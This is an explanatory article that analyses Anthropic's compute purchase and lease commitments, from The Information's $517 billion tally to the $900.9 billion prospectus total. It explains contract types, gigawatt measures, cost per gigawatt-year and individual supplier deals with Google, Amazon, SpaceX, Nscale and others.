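# Anthropic's $517 billion compute commitments compared with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

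## What is a compute commitment, and what do dollars and gigawatts measure?

In September 2026, OpenAI's reported plans for computing capacity were larger than the deals Anthropic had signed. But readers can't rank the companies from the published totals alone, because some add up contracts, some are forecasts, and some are money already spent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. All five need compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, to train models, run experiments and answer users. A compute commitment is a signed agreement to buy, rent or lease compute in the future. The industry states the size of a data center in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for around a million US homes. In September, the news outlet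 The Information totaled Anthropic's agreements at up to $517 billion for at least 14.8 gigawatts. By November 10, Anthropic was reporting $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI had told investors that it expected to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*.

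### What a lab buys, and why it orders early

A lab needs chips, buildings, electricity, and people and software to keep the machines running. It can buy all of this as one cloud service from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or it can arrange the parts separately. Anthropic does both. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, describes one deal of the second kind. Anthropic leases more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, for five years from a company that exists only for this transaction. That company has lined up $34.5 billion of debt to buy the chips. The buildings are under separate contracts, and five projects raised about $15.2 billion of debt to construct them. A firm named Fluidstack rents the buildings and sublets them to Anthropic. At the site Epoch describes in most detail, Fluidstack's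 lease runs for an initial ten years.

Power contracts can add longer commitments. Anthropic's prospectus (Form S-1) lists some power and data center arrangements with initial terms of 20 years. A US company files this disclosure document before selling shares to the public. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out that such a contract will outlast several generations of chips.

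At the sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), builders needed between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so it has to guess at demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that customers go to competitors if the company has too little capacity, and that revenue might not cover the bills if it has too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, EconoTimes reports.

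Ordering compute late also costs money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at prices it described as significantly higher than in its multi-year deals. The company said this was a main reason for its operating loss that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

### From take-or-pay to forecast

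The firmest compute commitment is a take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion in such commitments in Anthropic's prospectus, as amended in early November. Of that, $121.3 billion is owed to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Even under these contracts, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity.

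A lease on chips or buildings binds the tenant for its term, but the lease starts and payments begin only when the owner hands over the machines or the building. Until then, a signed lease is called "not yet commenced". Anthropic had about $321.4 billion of these leases at the end of June 2026, with start dates from 2026 to 2028, according to Global Data Center Hub.

The next type is the terminable commitment, which one or both sides may end early. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported on a contract with SpaceX, the owner of the Colossus data centers. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month for about three years. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either party can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Three months of fees come to $3.75 billion, about a twelfth of the total. Anthropic's minimum commitment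 is somewhat higher, because neither side can give notice during an initial period. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) dates the first opportunities to terminate the two SpaceX agreements to January and March 2027. The clause also puts Anthropic at risk of losing the capacity, because SpaceX can end the contract too.

A conditional commitment takes effect only if something else happens, so Anthropic may not get the capacity even if it wants all of it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility, and Nscale, another smaller cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing.

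A letter of intent is even weaker. The parties say they intend to make a contract, usually without binding themselves to do so. Microsoft signed one in March 2026 for an Nscale campus in West Virginia and dropped the project that summer. Anthropic then took its place, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. A spring tally that counted letters of intent would have credited the site to Microsoft instead of Anthropic.

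The least binding figure is a spending forecast, which is what a company tells investors it expects to spend, whether or not it has signed contracts. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts is a similar forecast, stated in power instead of dollars. Anthropic's October prospectus also includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031, but the company leaves that sum out of its table of commitments.

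Companies that own their data centers, as Google and Meta largely do, instead report capital expenditure, the money they spend on buildings and equipment that they will own. Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. A year's capital expenditure buys machines that will run for several years, while a commitment total adds up many future years of rent, which often includes the supplier's electricity, staff and profit. Creative Strategies, an analyst firm, warns against a similar mix-up, comparing one-time hardware sales with annual rental income. Adding capital expenditure to commitments can also count the same chips twice, because when Amazon builds a data center and rents it to Anthropic, the chips can appear in both Amazon's capital expenditure and Anthropic's commitments.

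### What a gigawatt measures

A figure in gigawatts can refer to the power used by the AI chips, by all the computing equipment (the "IT power") or by the whole site. For a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load, Epoch AI estimates that the ordinary processors and networking parts in the servers bring power use to 1.53 times what the AI chips draw. The switches that connect the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4, which makes the site's total 2.44 times the chips' power. If such a site draws one gigawatt from outside, its AI chips use about 410 megawatts and all its computing equipment uses about 710.

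The last of those factors, site power divided by IT power, matters most for reading announcements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value. The five Fluidstack projects total 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Their site power would be between 1.7 and 2.0 gigawatts, and a press release could accurately give either the IT figure or the site figure.

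Gigawatt figures can refer to operating, contracted or planned capacity. Operating capacity has power and is in use now. Contracted capacity has a signed agreement behind it, and planned capacity may have only an announcement. These amounts differ widely. Blockport reports that OpenAI claimed 1.9 gigawatts for 2025 and Anthropic 1.4, which is about a tenth of what Anthropic had under contract by September 2026. Some of that contracted capacity does not yet have a site. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could match only 5.9 to 9.6 of Anthropic's roughly 15 gigawatts to particular sites.

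Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will abandon or shrink 51% of the giant projects they proposed between 2021 and 2024. Those proposals came from the whole industry and mostly predate the labs' current deals, so the rate does not apply directly to OpenAI's or Anthropic's plans, but it is a reason to give planned gigawatts less weight than built ones. Sites that do get built open in stages. In late 2025, Epoch forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater data center would start its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation in September 2027. Companies do not always make clear whether a capacity figure is for the first phase or for full operation.

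One operating gigawatt can still provide more computing than another because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites doubles in a little under two years. If the trend holds, a gigawatt that opens in 2028 will provide about twice as much computing as one that opened in 2026.

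To compare sites, Epoch converts each one's computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Most large training runs use this low-precision format. Where Epoch does not know how many chips a site holds, it estimates the number by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including overheads. H100-equivalents suit training better than answering users, which can be limited by how quickly a chip moves data to and from memory rather than by its arithmetic speed. Creative Strategies expects memory speed per dollar to improve much more slowly than arithmetic speed per dollar. Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so the computing capacity it gets from a gigawatt also varies.

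### What one gigawatt costs to build and equip

Epoch AI currently estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, building and utility works. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, because fewer servers fit under the same limit.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, put the cost of a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation at up to $47 billion. Of that, $32 billion is for 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Goldman Sachs assumes $15 billion per gigawatt for the data center without its chips, plus $2.5 billion for each gigawatt of new power supply. Estimates also varied in late 2025, when the brokerage Bernstein estimated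 $35 billion and Nvidia cited $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suspected that Nvidia's figure was based on future, more expensive chips.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which chips the estimator assumes and whether the price includes a power plant. Epoch uses one cost per watt for all hardware, so its $38 billion is a reasonable average but a poor guide to any single site. Chips' share of the cost varies less. At the West Virginia campus, which includes its own power plant, chips account for $47 billion of a projected $71 billion, or about two thirds, which is close to the share in Epoch's model.

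### Putting contracts on one scale

Contract dollars are harder to compare than construction costs. Anthropic's obligations run from one to 20 years, and the totals do not discount for time, so a dollar due next year counts the same as a dollar due in 2045, when the last payments fall. At an interest rate of 8%, $1 billion due in 2045 is worth about $230 million today. Payments also build up slowly. Anthropic expects to owe $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the first twelve months.

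Commitments also differ in what they cover. A building lease, a chip lease and a full cloud service can each be labeled "one gigawatt". In Epoch's case study, the Fluidstack buildings are there to house the leased TPUs, so adding the two deals' gigawatts would count the same capacity twice, though adding their dollars is correct. Even within one document, the total depends heavily on what is included. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) derives at least $475 billion of cloud purchases from the October prospectus, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases included.

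A simple ratio removes the effect of size and length:

cost per gigawatt-year = total dollars / (gigawatts × years)

Suppose a lab signs a $50 billion contract for one gigawatt over five years. The formula gives 50 / (1 × 5), or $10 billion per gigawatt-year. If the capacity arrives evenly over the first two years, the lab gets one gigawatt-year from that period and three from the rest, so the cost rises to $12.5 billion per gigawatt-year. If the contract's gigawatt also refers to site power, with an overhead factor of 1.2, the cost is $15 billion per gigawatt-year of IT power, which is 50% more than the first figure for the same contract.

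Epoch AI estimates that a large US cloud company pays about $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt of IT power, which provides a benchmark for such results. The estimate depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts, ranging from $13 billion a year if it lasts three years to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity makes up roughly 7% of the cost, according to theCUBE Research's reading of Epoch AI's model.

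In Epoch's model, an owner recovers 24% of the price of servers and networking each year, and 13% of the price of the building. At those rates, the owner would recover about $6.2 billion a year on the $26 billion of hardware above and $1.6 billion on the $12 billion building. A contract that works out at $2 billion per gigawatt-year is therefore very likely a lease on a building without chips, regardless of how it was announced, while one at $10 billion or more probably covers the full service plus the supplier's margin.

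## Which deals make up the $517 billion and 14.8 gigawatts?

Google and Amazon account for about 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts and more than $300 billion of the $517 billion. Anthropic spread the rest over eleven other suppliers, including Microsoft, SpaceX and companies that began as bitcoin miners.

The Information, not Anthropic, calculated both totals. Its *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published on September 6, 2026, adds up the deals that companies had announced or journalists had reported since October 2025. The $517 billion is a maximum ("up to"), presumably because Anthropic can leave some contracts early and may not use others in full. The capacity is "at least" 14.8 gigawatts. Some suppliers never disclosed how much capacity they had sold, and The Information acknowledged that there may be unreported deals, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев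 Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). The tally also leaves out 1 to 2 gigawatts that Anthropic had reserved before October 2025.

Estimates of Anthropic's committed capacity vary a lot. Two days before The Information published, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) added up Anthropic's deals "from chips to power" and got more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade, up from 2 at the start of 2026. The Information's figure plus the earlier reservations comes to 16 or 17 gigawatts. Double counting of buildings and the chips inside them may explain part of the difference.

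The prospectus totals are separate counts. One of them, $518 billion, covers six partners over a decade, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, so its closeness to The Information's figure is a coincidence. The latest total, from November, is $900.9 billion.

### Why Anthropic bought so quickly

Around December 2025, Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By then it had signed its first large TPU deal with Google and contracts with Microsoft and Fluidstack. Nearly all the other deals in the tally date from April to August 2026.

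Demand then grew for Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests software, and Cowork, a similar agent for office work. The growth surprised the company, The Information reported. Agents need more computing than chatbots. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* describes how a chatbot answers one question and stops, while a coding agent inspects files, runs commands, checks the results and fixes its mistakes. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By early April it had passed $30 billion, and the number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months, Anthropic (2026) announced. Parekh puts the run rate above $65 billion by September.

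When Anthropic announced its Amazon contract in April, it admitted that growth had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. In May it took over a SpaceX data center and on the same day doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code on its paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Global Data Center Hub notes that the company also wrote in its prospectus that it had underestimated its compute needs. Usage limits and peak-hour slowdowns are hard to explain without excess demand, although a company selling shares has reason to describe its problem as too many customers.

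The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that Anthropic is pressing its partners to finish sooner because each server it plugs in early could be very profitable. This later newsletter puts the signed deals at $530 billion.

The September total is 2.9 times the $180 billion plan, but the two figures cover different periods. The plan stopped at 2029, while the Amazon contract runs to 2036 and one building lease into the late 2040s. A fairer comparison counts only payments due by the end of 2029. At an even pace, Anthropic would by then pay about $37 billion to Amazon, $120 billion to Google under the 2026 deal and $45 billion to SpaceX. These three contracts alone total roughly $200 billion, more than the old plan, though the sum would be somewhat lower if payments start slowly. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026)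 called the Google deal a change of strategy for a company that had been "relatively parsimonious" by the standards of the largest cloud companies.

### Who has confirmed what

The Amazon contract is the best documented of the large ones. Anthropic and Amazon have both said that it commits Anthropic to spending more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It covers the second through fourth generations of Amazon's Trainium chips, with an option on later ones. Anthropic expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of that capacity by the end of 2026.

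Google's share comes from two deals. The first, in October 2025, was for up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt, and press reports valued it at tens of billions of dollars, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the second, in April 2026, Google promised "multiple gigawatts" starting in 2027, partly through its cloud and partly as TPUs supplied through the chip company Broadcom (Google Cloud, 2026). Broadcom told securities regulators that its part was about 3.5 gigawatts, according to Pattanaik (2026), in *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic*. In May, Anthropic put the whole April deal at five gigawatts. Those five, Amazon's five and the one from October add up to the tally's 11 gigawatts.

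Neither Google nor Anthropic disclosed a price when they announced the second deal. The figure of about $200 billion over five years comes from The Information, which attributed it to one person with knowledge of the agreement, so 39% of the $517 billion depends on a single anonymous source. Google Cloud's backlog gives the figure some support. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, the backlog was more than $460 billion in signed future revenue, which is large enough to include a contract of this size. The $121.3 billion minimum that Sean found in Anthropic's amended prospectus doesn't contradict the report, because The Information described planned spending, which can exceed the guaranteed amount. Semafor also mentions $63 billion owed to Broadcom by 2027, but it is unclear whether the $200 billion includes that money.

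Anthropic announced that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The price of $1.25 billion a month comes from SpaceX's prospectus and also covers capacity at Colossus 2, but Anthropic didn't say how much capacity it would use there. The SpaceX deals have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

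Outsiders can check some of the smaller contracts more easily than others. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, filed its 20-year lease of a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, with US regulators, and is to hand over the site between late 2027 and early 2028. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, announced its contract in a press release, but Cape Fear Advisors searched CoreWeave's 2026 filings and found no mention of Anthropic. Bloomberg first reported the Nscale contract, and *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out its terms. Two months later, Anthropic's prospectus described extensive commitments to Nscale, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026). Reuters reported the Lambda contract, for a site in Nueces County, Texas, and Tom's Guide adds that Nvidia will hold the lease on the building. Bloomberg also reported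 a $1.8 billion contract with Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, and *Anthropic's compute week* (sensemaker) dates the contract to May.

The least certain entry is a $10 billion contract announced by Volta Infra, a startup building in Norway, which did not name the customer. According to Park (2026), in *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents*, Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters could confirm only that the contract exists. Park also reports that AMD is to supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of its MI450 chips, starting in the first half of 2027, and to invest up to $5 billion in the company, which is the only sum published for the deal.

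In the table, a dash means that the source in the last column gives no figure.

| Date | Supplier | Capacity | Dollars | Length | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Google | More than 1 GW | Tens of billions (reported) | – | TPU | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft | About 1 GW | At least $30B | – | Nvidia GPU | Parekh |
| Nov 2025 | Fluidstack | – | $50B | – | – | Parekh |
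| Apr 2026 | Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | About $200B (reported) | 5 years | TPU | Anthropic, The Information |
| Apr 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 GW | More than $100B | 10 years | Trainium | Anthropic, Amazon |
| Apr 2026 | CoreWeave | – | $6.8B (reported) | Multi-year | – | Cape Fear Advisors |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | More than 300 MW, plus part of Colossus 2 | Up to $45B | To May 2029 | Nvidia GPU | Anthropic, Cape Fear Advisors |
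| May 2026 | Akamai | – | $1.8B (reported) | – | – | sensemaker |
| Jul 2026 | TeraWulf | About 401 MW | – | 20 years | – | Cape Fear Advisors |
| By Aug 2026 | AMD | 2 GW | – | – | AMD GPU | Park |
| Aug 2026 | Volta Infra | 133 MW | $10B (customer unconfirmed) | 6 years | Nvidia GPU | Park |
| Aug 2026 | Riot Platforms | 191 MW | $9.1B | – | – | ServerNews |
| Aug 2026 | Nscale | About 460 MW | $45B | 6 years | Nvidia GPU | Stanciuc |
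| Aug 2026 | Lambda | About 350 MW | $35B (reported) | 6 years | Nvidia GPU | Tom's Guide, Parekh |

The rows don't add up to The Information's totals. The stated capacities come to 15.8 gigawatts, or 13.8 without AMD, compared with the reported 14.8. AMD is the obvious candidate for double counting, because Anthropic may put AMD's chips in space that it rents under another contract on the list. The dollar amounts sum to about $533 billion, even counting AMD, TeraWulf and the first Google deal as zero. Dropping Riot and CoreWeave would bring the sum to $516.8 billion, but the figures are so round that the match could easily be a coincidence.

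The Nscale and Lambda contracts together cover roughly 810 megawatts for $80 billion over six years, or about $99 billion per gigawatt. Nscale accounts for 460 megawatts and Lambda's site for about 350. Parekh gives the combined capacity as "at least 460 megawatts", which is wrong, or at least misleading, because it leaves out Lambda's share. At that capacity, the contracts would come to $174 billion per gigawatt, more than three times even the high estimates of the cost of building one.

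That is still expensive, but the construction costs make it believable. Nscale plans 1.35 gigawatts for its $71 billion campus. Anthropic's 460 megawatts are about a third of that capacity, so its share of the cost is around $24 billion. The $45 billion contract is nearly twice that, and Nscale has to pay for fuel, staff and interest out of the difference before it makes a profit.

### What Anthropic pays per gigawatt

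Dividing $517 billion by 14.8 gigawatts gives an average of about $35 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a gigawatt costs a similar amount, but Anthropic's $35 billion is mostly rent, over periods from three to 20 years, and Anthropic won't own most of the machines at the end. The average also includes some contracts with unknown capacity, such as Fluidstack's, and others with unknown prices, such as TeraWulf's.

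Cost per gigawatt-year is more informative, but the Google and Amazon deals have different terms. Amazon's is roughly ten years, and Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) gives Google's as five. Parekh describes the deals together as more than $300 billion over roughly ten years, which works out to $300 billion / (11 gigawatts × 10 years), or about $2.7 billion per gigawatt-year, less than a quarter of Volta's price. Calculating each deal over its own term gives quite different results.

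| Deal | Calculation ($ billion / (GW × years)) | $ billion per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 / (5 × 10) | 2.0 |
| Riot, if its lease runs 20 years | 9.1 / (0.191 × 20) | 2.4 |
| Google and Broadcom | 200 / (5 × 5) | 8.0 |
| Volta Infra | 10 / (0.133 × 6) | 12.5 |
| Nscale | 45 / (0.46 × 6) | 16.3 |
| Lambda | 35 / (0.35 × 6) | 16.7 |

Riot's low price is typical of a lease on a building without chips. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's stated strategy is to secure buildings early and put off the larger spending on chips. A building lease adds capacity to the total at a low price, and Anthropic may get the chips later under a separate contract, which would raise the dollar total without adding capacity.

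Amazon's price is as low as Riot's, even though Amazon's contract includes chips. Slow delivery can't account for much of the low price. If capacity rose evenly from zero to 5 gigawatts over the first five years and then stayed there, Anthropic would get 37.5 gigawatt-years instead of 50, and the price would rise only from $2.0 billion to $2.7 billion per gigawatt-year. Cheaper chips probably help, since Amazon designs Trainium itself and doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin on it. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says that its chips perform well "at significantly lower cost", but he is selling them, and it would be extraordinary if they cut the cost of owning and running a gigawatt to a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate.

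The wording of the contract explains this better. Anthropic committed to "more than" $100 billion and secured "up to" 5 gigawatts, so the calculation divides its minimum payment by its maximum capacity. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year, $100 billion would pay for about 12 gigawatt-years, or an average of 1.2 gigawatts over the decade. If Anthropic takes all 5 gigawatts, its bill from Amazon will very likely be several times the sum in the tally. "Up to $517 billion" is therefore misleading for this contract, because the amount counted is a minimum.

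Google's price of $8.0 billion per gigawatt-year is slightly below Epoch AI's cost estimate, which would leave Google no profit. For this deal, gradual delivery is enough to close the gap, since the price rises to $10 billion if the capacity arrives evenly over the first two years. If the $63 billion for Broadcom is a separate sum, adding it would bring the price to $10.5 billion even with immediate delivery.

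Volta, Nscale and Lambda charge more partly because they buy chips from Nvidia and are small companies that borrow on worse terms than Google or Amazon. Volta and Nscale will both install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips under six-year contracts, yet Nscale's price is 30% higher. Electricity is too small a share of the cost to explain the gap, even if Norwegian hydropower is cheap. The reason may be that Volta's 133 megawatts cover the whole site and Nscale's 460 cover only the IT equipment. If the whole site uses 1.3 times as much power as the IT equipment, Volta's price would be $16.3 billion per gigawatt-year of IT power, the same as Nscale's.

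These prices also help to estimate the capacity missing from the SpaceX deal. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year. If that bought only the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, the price would be $50 billion per gigawatt-year, three times Nscale's. At Volta's and Nscale's rates, $15 billion would rent between 0.9 and 1.2 gigawatts, so most of the money probably pays for Colossus 2. If The Information's reporters counted only Colossus 1, the capacity behind the September contracts was at least half a gigawatt higher than they reported.

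## How much is Anthropic bound to pay, and how large is the total now?

Anthropic's latest reported total is $900.9 billion, from its amended prospectus of November 10. About half of that falls due by the end of 2030. A breakdown the company published on November 2 suggests that roughly three quarters of the total is firm. The rest comes from contracts that have unmet conditions or that one side can end.

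### What the September draft added up

Anthropic filed its prospectus confidentially in June. Reuters saw a draft and reported on September 29, in a story that KSL carried, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. The table breaks down that sum and includes newer figures from the public filings, as Sean and Forlini report them. The SpaceX row covers the contracts with xAI, which is part of SpaceX. A dash means neither Sean nor Forlini gives a newer figure.

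| Partner | September draft | October and November filings | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1B | At least $121.3B | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110B | At least $110.0B | Anthropic pays any shortfall and can leave only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $31.4B | At least $44.9B | Anthropic can leave if Microsoft breaches the contract, and can cancel undelivered capacity |
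| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2B | – | Neither side can cancel, except after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5B | Up to $120.5B | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| AMD | More than $20B | – | Several conditions |
| Total | $518.2B | | |

Anthropic described about 80% of the $518 billion as non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage. The first four rows add up to $413.7 billion, or 79.8% of the total, so the fifth not covered by that description is evidently SpaceX and AMD. Calling the total "at least" $518 billion isn't quite right, because it includes a maximum of $84.5 billion for SpaceX.

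The Information's tally of $517 billion is close to the draft's total but is made up differently. It includes about $375 billion for Google, Broadcom, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, compared with $498.2 billion in the draft. Most of the rest of The Information's total comes from contracts with smaller suppliers such as Fluidstack, Nscale and Lambda, which the draft's sum doesn't include.

### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

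Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version, followed on October 26. The company listed its obligations in several parts and left the total blank. Global Data Center Hub found $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and about $245 billion of further obligations from agreements that Anthropic signed or amended after June. These add up to about $832 billion, though Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap.

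On November 2, Anthropic disclosed the total it had previously left blank. It was $895.4 billion, which covers purchase commitments and leases in place on September 30 as well as later ones, according to Rijo. Eight days later, the total rose by $5.5 billion to $900.9 billion, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, and its shares began trading two days later.

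Only a small part of the increase since September comes from larger deals with the same partners. Google's minimum grew by $10.2 billion, Microsoft's by $13.5 billion and SpaceX's maximum by $36 billion. Together, these increases account for at most $59.7 billion of the $377 billion difference between the draft's total and the November 2 total. Most of the rest probably comes from suppliers outside the original six and from building leases. The public total also covers a longer period, running to 2045, while the draft covered roughly a decade, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026).

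The November total excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimates it will pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The actual amount will depend on how much capacity the suppliers offer, when they deliver it and on what terms. Including this estimated spending would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

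### Why the totals for October's filing disagreed

The October filing gave no total, so journalists calculated their own. Fortune published two articles with different totals on the same day. Kahn found at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini's total was $542 billion to $567 billion.

Kahn's lower figure includes $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Microsoft, which is exactly the sum of the three cloud minimums at the time, $269.4 billion, and SpaceX's $120.5 billion. Kahn's "at least" figure therefore includes the maximum for SpaceX, even though either side can end that contract early. The other $85 billion, for Nscale and Lambda, is close to the $80 billion that news reports gave for those two contracts in August.

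Forlini's range is harder to explain. It adds $417 billion of deals that Anthropic supposedly signed on December 31, 2025 to the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute that the company estimated for 2028 to 2031. The date can't be right, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, together only a quarter of $417 billion. It signed its Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026.

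"Subsequent to December 31, 2025" most likely means that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals after that date, not on it. Annual accounts usually include a note on "subsequent events", which lists important agreements made in the months after the financial year ends.

Forlini's total may also be low because it leaves out the cloud minimums, but the figures don't confirm this. Subtracting the minimums from $832 billion gives $562.6 billion, which is within Forlini's range only by coincidence, because that range includes the TPU estimate and the $832 billion does not.

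Growth in the first half of 2026 also suggests that the $417 billion includes the Google and Amazon contracts. Purchase commitments rose by $211 billion, about as much as the minimums in those two contracts would add, and leases rose by $271 billion. Without the two contracts, Anthropic would not have signed enough in those six months to reach $417 billion. Forlini's total is probably low because it excludes the $105 billion from before 2026 and most of the deals after June.

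### When the payments fall due

EconoTimes gives the schedule from the November 10 filing. The last two columns follow from it by subtraction and division.

| Period | Payments | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7B | 1 year | $71B |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9B | 3.25 years | $117B |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3B | 15 years | $30B |

The largest payments therefore come between late 2027 and 2030. Sean reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of about $39 billion. Its commitments for the next twelve months are 1.8 times that rate, and those for the following three years average about three times that rate.

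The payments drop after 2030 because Anthropic hasn't yet ordered most of the compute it will need in the 2030s, not because it expects to use less. Chip leases last about five years, and the Google and Microsoft contracts end in 2033. If the three cloud minimums are spread evenly over their terms, they account for about $118 billion of the payments after 2030. Much of the remaining $331 billion is presumably for buildings, power and chip leases that start late this decade.

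### How the minimums and chip leases bind Anthropic

Google's contract has a minimum-spend clause, often called a true-up. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the draft that Reuters saw. Anthropic and Google repeatedly amended the contract, raising the minimum from $111.1 billion in the draft to $114.5 billion on October 26 and $121.3 billion a week later. If Anthropic has bought only $100 billion of services when the contract ends in July 2033, it will owe Google another $21.3 billion and receive nothing for it. The clause sets no upper limit on spending.

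Amazon's contract has a similar clause and runs until April 2036. Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon commits an "uncured material breach", meaning it fails to do something important and doesn't fix it in the time allowed. Microsoft's contract, which started in November 2026, allows the same exit and also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that hasn't arrived. That right could be useful, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

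All of these exits protect Anthropic if a supplier fails, but it still has to pay if its customers leave. Sean calculates that the three minimums together average about $34 billion a year.

The chip leases are at least as strict, because lenders depend on the rent. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the company leasing TPUs to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom. If Anthropic could return the chips after a year, the leasing company would still owe most of that debt and would own chips that lose value quickly. The $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases is several times the debt, so it presumably covers many more chips than the leasing company has bought so far.

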